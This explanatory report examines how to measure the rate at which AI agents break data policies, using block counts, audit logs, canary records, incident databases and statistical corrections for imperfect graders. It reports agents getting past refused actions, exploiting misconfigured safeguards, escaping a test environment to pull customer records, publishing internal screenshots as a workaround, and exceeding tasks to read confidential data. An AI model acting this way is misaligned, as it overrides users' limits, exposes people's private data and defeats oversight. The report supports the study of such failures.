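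Users also choose their own mode, and some choose according to risk. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode by default. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode for his most sensitive work on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same when Claude Code reviews other people's code on his behalf. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work where level 7 damage is possible, and they would show more serious harm even if both modes prevented it equally well.

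Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence that auto mode is safer in at least one respect. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89%. Flagging and choice of mode didn't affect that comparison. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with their own work. The study supports the direction of the difference in the flagged sessions, but it can't show how large the difference is in ordinary use.

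The comparison leaves out a third group of users, those who start sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. These sessions make up a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, and Anthropic gave no harm rate for the flagged ones. An overall rate for Claude Code would have to include these sessions.

### What a count of blocked actions measures

Counts of blocked actions are easier to collect because the safeguard records each refusal. Gusto's figure, a refusal in about 10% of sessions, is one such count. Vorwerck attributes it to one team's own analysis and takes it as evidence that the safeguard is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. The figure does show that the safeguard is active, but the same 10% could come from an agent that rarely breaks policy and a safeguard that blocks many harmless actions, or from an agent that often breaks policy and a safeguard that misses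 most violations.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent wasn't necessarily attempting a violation. Auto mode makes errors, and it also blocks some actions because it's unclear whether the user would object. In Anthropic's example, an agent tried to share a script through a public code-sharing service to get help with a fault, and auto mode blocked it because the user might consider the script confidential. If the user would have been happy to publish the script, auto mode followed its rules but blocked a harmless action.

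Auto mode's classifier never checks many of the agent's actions. In the design Anthropic described, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere. An agent that opened a restricted file with its ordinary reading tool would therefore commit a violation without adding to the block count. The exemption is sensible for a coding tool, which reads files constantly, but it means the block count omits much of the unauthorised access a data protection officer would want to count.

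Block counts also depend on each company's settings, so the same agent could produce quite different counts under the three arrangements Vorwerck describes. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, and these rules apply before the classifier sees an action. Gusto sends requests to many outside tools through a separate checkpoint that limits what agents can do. By contrast, Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told auto mode not to approve messages to other people, so it refuses even proper emails.

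An agent may keep trying after a safeguard correctly refuses an action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes a test that begins just after such a refusal. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying something very similar again. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured safeguard. GPT-6 Astra did neither. In a provider's count of blocked actions, a repeated attempt adds another block, while a violation completed through a workaround is missed.

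A falling block count can mean that the safeguard is missing more violations. Suppose an agent attempts 100 violations in a month and the safeguard blocks 90. An update then makes the safeguard less sensitive, and it blocks only 60 of the next 100. The block count has fallen by a third, while completed violations have risen from 10 to 40. A manager who saw only the block count might think the agent had improved.

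### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published similar counts for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it can ask a second agent for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for OpenAI's own staff.

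In an illustration of the results using 10,000 actions, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review and asked permission for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Seven refusals are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The 0.07% is compatible with Gusto's 10%, because Gusto's team counted sessions. If refusals are independent, a session of 150 actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one at that rate. The two companies' agents may therefore be running into their safeguards about equally often. However, the safeguards have different rules, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings. They also point out that an agent could misbehave inside the sandbox without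 the reviewer seeing it. As in Claude Code, an agent can read the wrong file without triggering a review.

OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day it released GPT-6 Astra, that it had begun monitoring all external use of the model for misaligned behaviour. According to the system card, the monitor examines the model's actions and written reasoning in real time and intervenes in severe cases. Because the monitor covers every external request, OpenAI could divide the number of flags by the total traffic to get a rate. Anthropic's flagged-session analysis lacks that total. The monitor's mistakes would still affect the rate, as would its lack of information about each customer's data policies. The announcement came too early to include any results from customers' traffic.

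Some of the many other percentages in the system card come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these from real conversations but chose difficult ones that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In a separate set of adversarial workplace tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a data exfiltration rate of 4.5% with its default instructions on when to ask for confirmation. The card's closest figure to an incidence rate is far lower. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with the new model, OpenAI's monitor raised a serious flag in 0.063% of them.

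## What audit logs add inside an organisation

A provider that monitors an office agent's emails usually can't check who is allowed to receive the information in them. The organisation that runs the agent can, because it sets the permissions and writes many of the rules. Its audit log records who or what accessed which resource, when, and under what authority. Companies kept such logs long before they had AI agents, mainly to investigate staff and intruders, so the logs often lack details that a reviewer needs to judge an agent.

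### One email in the log

Suppose a clerk at the boiler company asks the office agent to tell a landlord when the engineer is coming. The landlord's tenant has told the company in confidence that she is ill and needs the heating back quickly, and the company keeps her message as a note in his customer record. Only booking staff and engineers may see health notes. The agent opens the record, checks the rota and emails the landlord that the engineer will come on Tuesday, earlier than planned, because his tenant is ill.

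The agent has disclosed the tenant's illness to the wrong person. To recognise this from the log, a reviewer needs six pieces of information.

| Field | Entry in the log | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Office agent, version 12 | Whether the agent or the clerk sent the email |
| Person it acts for | The booking clerk | Whose instructions and permissions applied |
| Authority granted | Read customer records and the rota; email the customer about the booking | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
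| Resource and sensitivity label | Customer record, with a note labelled "health, staff only" | Whether the agent had read anything restricted |
| Destination | The landlord's address, outside the company | Who received the data |
| Policy version | Version 7, in force since 1 June | Which rules applied that day |

The agent had permission for each of its three tool calls, so a log that recorded only approvals and refusals would contain three approvals. The reviewer can see the violation by checking the note's label against the email's destination. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They ask how to determine the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result.

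The policy version matters because reviewers may read the log months later. If the rule on health notes took effect on 1 June, the same email sent in May would not have broken it.

Even with all six fields, the reviewer can't be sure that the email contained the note, since a mail server's log may include the address and time but not the text. The company could store the text as well, but the log would then hold another copy of the tenant's health data. Alternatively, its software could attach the label of everything the agent reads to everything it sends afterwards. Booth and colleagues propose to explore this general approach to tracking data through an agent. But this method would give the email a health label even if it mentioned only the date.

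### Why the agent acted

The log shows that a disclosure probably happened, but often not why. The clerk may have told the agent to explain the new date, or the agent may have added the reason to be helpful. An attacker could also have planted an instruction in an email the agent read earlier. The provider has the conversation, which would usually show which of these happened. But the provider would see a polite email about a change of date, with no sign that the company restricts health notes.

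The deployer can also keep the conversation, because its own software sends it to the provider. The drive and the mail server never receive the conversation, so their logs have to be linked to it. The simplest way is for the deployer's software to give each request an identifier and write it into every record. Without an identifier, an analyst has to match entries by time, which becomes unreliable when the agent is working on several requests at once.

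The records should also show what the clerk authorised. An entry showing that she read and approved the draft is stronger evidence than one showing only that she started the session. If she did approve it, she was partly responsible for the mistake. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

### From log entries to a rate

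Labels that follow data produce too many false alarms to be used for blocking emails, but they are useful for counting opportunities to break the policy. The boiler company has 30,000 sessions in 30 days. Suppose the log shows that in 1,500 of them the agent opened a record with a private note and then emailed the customer. Staff read those emails and find that 30 disclosed the note. The violation rate is 30 / 1,500 = 2% of sessions with an opportunity, and 30 / 30,000 = 0.1% of all sessions.

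The closest published figures come from a security vendor, Harmonic Security, and measure sensitive data in employees' prompts and uploads, not violations by agents. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that 8.5% of tens of thousands of employee prompts in 2024 contained sensitive information. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that 4.4% of a million prompts and 22% of 20,000 uploaded files did in April to June 2025. SecurityBrief reports a share of 2.6% for a set of 22.4 million prompts.

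These percentages count sensitive data in what employees sent to AI tools. Some of those cases may have broken no rule, such as an employee pasting a customer's address into an approved tool. The count also leaves out anything an agent sends, such as the email to the landlord. The fall from 8.5% to 2.6% could be due to employees becoming more careful or to a change in the companies, tools or definitions covered. Harmonic also has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks.

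### Missing entries

When an agent signs in with a clerk's account, the log records its actions under the clerk's name. Suppose the log contains 1,000 record openings by that account, ten of which broke a policy. If the agent made 900 of the openings but only two of the violations, its violation rate was about 0.2%, while the rate for the whole account is 1%. The account's rate can also understate the agent's if the employee breaks policy less often than the agent does.

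Shared accounts also make it unclear what the agent was authorised to do. An agent signed in as a manager can open every personnel file the manager can, and the log will record each opening as authorised, whatever the task was. Giving the agent its own identity, linked to the person it acts for, addresses both problems. Booth and colleagues include both the identity and the link in their proposed work.

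Some logs record a tool call but not its result. If the agent searched for the landlord's name and the log has only the search term, a reviewer can't tell whether the tenant's note came back. If the log shows only a request to send an email, that could be a completed violation or a failed attempt.

Agents that run on an employee's own computer may never appear in a central log. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the PC's environment variables, which are settings the computer keeps for its programs, and leaked live passwords. Reading these variables would leave no trace in the logs of a shared drive or mail server.

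Companies also delete logs, partly because privacy law limits how long they may keep them. Evidence of a leak can arrive long after it happened. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many model providers, published *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* in November 2026. It links to a notice from one provider, Together, about prompts leaked in June and July. By then, a customer that kept its logs for 90 days could no longer look up what its agents had sent in those months.

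Gaps like these can bias a rate because the missing sessions may differ from the rest. Suppose logged sessions at the boiler company have a violation rate of 0.16%, but a fifth of all sessions run on laptops outside the log and have five times that rate. The overall rate is then

0.8 × 0.16% + 0.2 × 0.8% ≈ 0.29%

or nearly double the logged one. To find such gaps, the company could have agents carry out 100 known actions on its servers and laptops, then count how many appear in the log with all six fields.

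### Unfinished standards

A common format would help companies compare their logs, but the main efforts to create one were still drafts or in progress when last reported in 2026. Booth and colleagues' paper, which was open for comment until 2 April, proposes a project and a practice guide. It lists existing standards that could supply parts of the record, such as OAuth, which issues tokens that show what a program may do, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify. The paper leaves open how to make an agent's log tamper-proof. The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, such as one that a landlord might use to query his bookings.

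OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, is working on a shared vocabulary for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers spans, which are timed records of single steps, and has the status "Development". Greptime (2026) lists recent additions, including details of tool calls and conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June but had made no official release there by 21 August. Even with a common vocabulary, the boiler company's sensitivity labels and policy versions have to come from its own systems.

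Two formal standards are further along. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* also lists the international text as a final draft. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers events that deployers should monitor. It is meant to support the EU's AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. An agent that books boiler engineers probably isn't high-risk, so the company may have to decide for itself what to log.

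### Planted records

A company's log covers only its own systems. To find data that has left them, the company can run a seeded test. It plants marked but harmless records, which security staff call canaries, and counts how often they turn up elsewhere. The boiler company could add 200 invented customers to its database, each with a working email address used for nothing else. If a sales message arrives at one of those addresses, someone has probably misused the record or passed it on.

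The audit log shows how many times agents opened the invented records, which is the denominator for the rate. If agents opened them 4,000 times in a year and four of those openings led to a message at a planted address, the measured rate is 0.1% of openings. The true rate could be higher, because a leak goes undetected if the recipient never uses the address. The rate could also differ for real customers, because invented customers don't need routine services such as an engineer's visit. This test would therefore catch an agent that exported the whole customer list but not one that told a landlord about his tenant's illness.

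The security company Dragos used canaries to test AI services. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company planted them in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and ignored requests for zero data retention. Under that setting, a provider should not store prompts after processing them. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026, and each contained its own web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. When someone tried to use a key, Dragos could identify the prompt, model and privacy setting it came from.

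In the largest breach, in late October, attackers copied everything Dragos sent to one provider during several brief periods and obtained a couple of hundred keys. None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told it (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so no model's behaviour could have caused those leaks. Dragos also found that some sellers on an online marketplace for AI services had switched on logging and collected customers' prompts.

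The study therefore measures leakage through AI services and their supply chains as well as agent misconduct. If the office agent sent the tenant's note to an approved provider and a thief copied it there, the agent would have followed company policy and the audit log would contain an ordinary request. The log's destination field might also be incomplete. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took through AI services, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

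Dividing the thefts by the prompts would not give a useful incidence rate. The couple of hundred keys stolen in the largest breach came from about 0.01% of the two million prompts, but the attackers took everything during those brief periods. Dragos also chose which services to test and when, so its prompts don't represent any customer's traffic. Counting alarms would be even less useful, because the attackers made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems with the stolen keys.

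A triggered canary doesn't always mean theft, either. Dragos found that the systems of a Chinese AI lab it didn't name had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, attributed similar behaviour in its own systems to security monitoring, which had extracted links from some requests, stored them and opened some automatically. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. Storing links from zero-retention requests may still have broken a data policy, but an investigator can't tell that kind of violation from a break-in by the alarm alone.

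A company could adapt the method to its agents by planting a different canary in each place. If a canary from a restricted file turned up outside the company and the log showed that the agent had emailed it, the agent would be the likely source. If the agent had sent the canary only to the model provider, the company should check the provider first.

OpenRouter removed three providers after the study and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points through which providers offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were only precautionary, so 125 isn't a count of failures. OpenRouter is now adapting the test to run continuously. If it sends each provider a fixed number of seeded prompts every month and publishes the results, customers could compare leakage between providers and over time.

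## What incident reports can and cannot count

Companies mostly keep their telemetry and audit logs private, so people outside usually learn about violations from incident reports, in which a company, researcher, government agency or journalist describes a particular case. A good report gives more detail about what went wrong than most logs do. But incident reports are a poor basis for estimating an incidence rate, because many violations probably go unreported and nobody knows how much agent use the reported cases came from.

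### From event to record

A violation enters a public database only if someone notices it, works out that an agent was responsible and reports it, and the editors accept the report. Cases drop out at every step. When the boiler company's agent told a landlord that his tenant was ill, the landlord may not have known that this broke a rule, and the tenant may never have found out. If she did complain, the company might have blamed the clerk, especially if the agent had used the clerk's account. If the company traced the email to the agent, it might apologise to the tenant and tell nobody else. Even if an editor heard about the case, there might be too little public evidence for an entry.

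The table follows 10,000 minor violations, such as opening the wrong customer's record, and ten serious ones, such as posting a customer database publicly. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Minor violations left | Serious violations left |
|---|---|---|
| The violation happened | 10,000 | 10 |
| Someone noticed it | 500 | 8 |
| Someone traced it to an agent | 200 | 6 |
| Someone reported it publicly | 2 | 3 |
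| Editors accepted the report | 1 | 3 |

The database ends up with four records from 10,010 violations. Three of the four describe serious violations, although only about one in a thousand violations overall was serious.

In general,

records = V × n × a × r × e

where V is the number of violations, n is the share that someone notices, and a, r and e are the shares that survive attribution, reporting and editing. If companies install better monitoring and n doubles, the number of records doubles even though the agents behave as before. A law that obliges companies to report breaches could have the same effect through r. An analyst with good estimates of all four shares could work back to V, but would still need the number of sessions to calculate an incidence rate. Incident databases don't collect that number, so their totals are numerators without a denominator.

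### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and gives each incident a number. Its definition of an incident is broad, with examples including a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that crashes a market. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's earlier roundup for November to January.

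Part of that rise came from one editor's search of local news in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, and went back through the coverage for older cases that the foreign press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Without them the rise would have been 23%. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. In the roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) describes its entries as a snapshot of the public record and "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

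Entries can also arrive years late. One of the incidents added between May and July was a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Our World in Data charts the database's yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and cautions that the figures for past years keep changing. The count for the most recent year is therefore likely to rise as editors add late entries.

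Few of the entries are about agents that break data policies. Atherton put 11 of the 148 in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One of them concerns an internal agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Several others concern criminals who used AI for phishing or ransomware. A different group, for public-sector decisions and civil rights, includes an allegation that engineers broke Indian students' privacy rights by processing their data with Google's Gemini. Anyone counting data violations therefore has to read the entries one by one. By late September the front page of the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1697, in which a police officer, not an agent, reportedly used a licence-plate system to track a woman he was seeing.

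The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically. It takes news articles from the Event Registry service, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to summarise each event and label it as an incident or a hazard (something that could lead to harm). In early October 2026 the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,000 in mid-September. That was more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database listed.

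Some OECD entries describe events in which nothing went wrong. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) covers a general warning from India's cybersecurity agency, and its summary ends "No specific incidents reported." Another OECD entry covers an experiment in which simulated agents developed their own shorthand. These entries should not be counted as violations, though they may be worth a regulator's attention.

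Because the monitor is built from news, its total also depends on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator of that share is news events, not agent use. If coverage of incidents doubled while coverage of AI in general quadrupled, the share would halve, whatever had happened to the rate of violations per session. Journalists also prefer some cases to others. A leak at a famous company can produce dozens of articles, while a boiler company's email to a landlord would be unlikely to appear even in the local paper.

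### Screenshots from 343 firms

Outsiders occasionally find violations by looking for their traces. In September 2026 the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation of images that coding agents in customer use had placed in public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Developers had asked the agents to change how a piece of software looked and to show colleagues the result. The agents couldn't attach images to a private project with their usual tools, so they posted the screenshots publicly.

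Glow found more than 13,000 images from 343 organisations (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). The images showed unreleased features and, in the case of a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a utility company's billing records.

The affected companies had little chance of noticing the leaks. In 93% of cases, some images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Security scanners often miss such leaks too, because they look for text and can't read images. The manufacturer's billing records were still public when Glow contacted it. The "noticed" step therefore depended almost entirely on one outside company deciding to search.

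The number of violations depends on the unit counted. The same finding is 13,000 violations if each image counts, over 900 if each code repository does, and 343 if each firm does. A database might record all of it as a single incident. The average is about 38 images per firm, but more than a thousand came from one software vendor, where over a dozen agents had saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week of its first use.

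It is also uncertain whether some of the images were published on an agent's initiative or a developer's. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers ran a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent found this program and decided to use it. Elsewhere, a developer may have chosen it, and the agent may only have followed established practice. Glow reproduced the workaround in its laboratory with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which shows that an agent can arrive at it without being told to, though not that this happened in every case. Glow is also a security vendor with a commercial interest in the finding.

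No one has published how many screenshots agents handled properly over the same period. If agents attached a million images to code reviews, 13,000 leaks would be 1.3% of them, but if they attached 100 million, it would be 0.013%. Both percentages could be too low, since Glow could find only images that were still public and it could recognise as internal.

Still, the report describes a situation that test designers could easily have overlooked, in which an agent has to show a colleague a picture and has no private way to do it. A provider could search a sample of its traffic for that situation and measure how often it occurs and how often the agent publishes the picture.

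*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported the finding the day after Glow's post, as did an article by Corvin in another outlet. Both relied on the same investigation, so an analyst should count them once and not treat them as independent confirmation.

### Agents under test

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said in October 2026 that AI agents had exceeded their assigned tasks during test runs and read confidential records in Indian organisations' live systems, without any of the organisations detecting it (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that the records included personal data and that every case came to light only because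 an AI provider disclosed it after an internal review. CERT-In named neither the providers nor the organisations.

These cases suggest that organisations are bad at noticing agents in their systems, but the detection rate may not be zero. An organisation that spotted an agent early and shut it out would have had no stolen records to report. The providers may also have missed cases or found them late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

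CERT-In's advisory also covers criminals who used AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. An analyst should count those cases separately, because the person directing the agent wanted the violation to happen.

It can take time to tell the two kinds apart, as WorkOS found. The company, which sells sign-in software to other businesses, discovered on 30 October that someone had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. The records included contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales and support conversations. In its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS said it had found signs of an AI-assisted hacking tool and discussed the rise of attacks by agents. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed the case among other hacks.

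Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) changed the explanation, attributing the access to a security researcher's agent, which had left its isolated test environment during a benchmark evaluation. The researcher had contacted WorkOS after reading the first bulletin, and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs. The researcher said they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

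A database editor would have filed this case as a criminal attack on 4 November and as an agent exceeding its task on 6 November. If the researcher had kept quiet, the first classification might never have been corrected. WorkOS might also have missed the event. The agent first got in on 25 October, and an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system five days later. If the agent had read only a few records, the employee might not have noticed anything.

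The Indian and WorkOS cases were real violations, and happening during a test made them no less harmful to the people whose data the agents read. But they provide little evidence of how often a customer's office agent breaks a policy, because the agents were under evaluation, and the WorkOS evaluation tested hacking ability. The rate of such cases should be calculated per evaluation run. If there were five incidents in a million test runs and five in a billion customer sessions, pooling them would give a rate of about one in 100 million. That is double the true rate for customers and 1/500 of the true rate for tests.

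### Estimating the cases nobody saw

A company that has two separate lists of violations can estimate how many are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks and releases them, and later catches 100 again. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds around 500.

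At the boiler company, suppose that staff reported 40 violations in one quarter and a log review found 60, with 12 on both lists. The company has seen 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different violations. Staff reported 12 of the 60 in the log review, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all violations, the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use a version by Douglas Chapman:

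(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (41 × 61) / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both. The estimate implies that about 103 violations went unseen. It is imprecise because only 12 cases overlap, and an approximate 95% interval for the total number of violations runs from about 120 to 265. The company also knows how many sessions it ran, a figure that public databases lack. If it ran 90,000 that quarter, including the unseen violations raises its estimated incidence rate from 98 to 212 per 100,000 sessions.

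The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a violation's chance of being on the other. In practice, the more noticeable violations tend to appear on both. An email that sends the whole customer list to a stranger will probably alarm a member of staff and stand out in the log, but opening a single wrong record may go unnoticed in both places. The next table gives an invented example in which the true total is 300.

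| Type of violation | True number | Staff reports | Log review | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 30 | 36 | 10.8 |
| Quiet | 200 | 10 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All | 300 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 60 and 12 as before, so Chapman's formula again gives 191, which is more than a third too low. Most of the overlap comes from conspicuous violations, which makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate misses quiet violations that neither list caught.

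One remedy is to apply the formula to each type separately, but this leaves very few cases. The formula would estimate about 91 quiet violations if two of them were on both lists, and 274 if none were. A third list, such as customers' complaints, would let the company check whether the first two tend to include the same cases. More lists won't help count violations that could never appear on any of them, such as those by an agent on a laptop that keeps no log, if its user never notices them.

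Other mistakes push the estimate up. Staff may stop reporting violations they expect the log review to find, which shrinks the overlap. The company may also miss that two differently worded entries describe the same violation. Missing two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 191 to 226.

In the Indian cases, the providers had a list of incidents, but the affected organisations had found none, so the second list was empty. With n₂ and m both zero, Chapman's formula returns n₁, the number the providers disclosed. That isn't evidence that the providers found every incident, because an empty list can't be used to estimate how many the other list missed.

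An analyst could try the same method on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor by matching their entries. But both depend heavily on the press, so they are likely to include a leak at a well-known company and miss one that stays private. The result would be closer to an estimate of how many incidents journalists might cover, which would almost certainly exclude the email about the landlord's tenant.

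## Correcting for detectors that make mistakes

An automated grader can check every action an agent takes, so it can find violations that employees and journalists missed. But it also flags harmless actions, so the flag rate (the share of cases it flags) includes false alarms as well as violations.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier that decides which actions Claude Code's auto mode blocks. The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and its slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

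| Test set | Cases | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless calls flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is a violation. This prevalence, the share of cases that really are violations, is an assumption for the sake of the example, as Anthropic did not publish one. With the error rates for both stages and the 17% miss rate, a million calls would produce

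correct flags: 100 × 0.83 = 83

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

share of flags that are correct: 83 / 4,083 ≈ 2%

The flag rate would be 0.41%, about 41 times the true violation rate. If 1 call in 100 were a violation, 68% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. This share, called precision, therefore depends on how common violations are in the traffic as well as on the classifier.

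Auto mode can still be a good safeguard with a precision of 2%, because according to Anthropic, the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. But anyone counting violations has to remove the false alarms first.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. Let p be the prevalence, s the grader's sensitivity, a its false-positive rate and f the flag rate. Flags come either from violations that the grader catches or from harmless cases that it wrongly flags, so

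f = p × s + (1 − p) × a = a + p × (s − a)

and solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

In the example, the unrounded flag rate is 0.40826%, and (0.0040826 − 0.004) / (0.83 − 0.004) = 0.0001, which is the prevalence we started with. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the formula for estimating failure rates, and notes that the formula assumes the grader does better than random guessing.

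The correction worked here only because we knew the error rates exactly. Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a sample and corresponds to about 40 flags in 10,000 calls. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%, a range 25 times as wide as the prevalence we are trying to estimate. Rounding also matters because any rate between 0.35% and 0.45% rounds to 0.4%. If the true false-positive rate were 0.35%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.07%, seven times the 0.01% we assumed. If it were 0.45%, the formula would give a negative number of violations.

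*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate, including the uncertainty in both error rates. With unlimited traffic and Anthropic's test sets, the formula gives a margin of about 0.15 percentage points either side of 0.01%. The estimate is therefore compatible with anything from no violations to about one in 600 calls.

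The sensitivity is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. That interval comes from the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. For x misses in n cases, its limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

= (10.92 ± 5.68) / 55.84

for nine misses in 52 cases. The sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 91%. If we knew the false-positive rate exactly, this would only move the estimated prevalence between about 0.009% and 0.012%. Chance error in the false-positive rate does far more damage, because it affects the 999,900 harmless calls rather than the 100 violations.

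By chance, nearly half of all test sets of 10,000 harmless calls would give a false-positive rate above the flag rate, which would make the estimated prevalence negative. Analysts tend to replace such results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used the correction to estimate how often items from different scientific reviews were similar. Its classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any flag rate below that became an estimate of zero. Such a zero shows only that the grader produced no more flags than false alarms alone would explain.

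### Error rates that change with the cases

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often in real traffic as it did in testing. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Violations that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and the classifier may miss those more often. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" is asking it to tidy a proposed code change, not authorising it to overwrite the project's history.

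In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates when the limits of a task were unstated. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, although the benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

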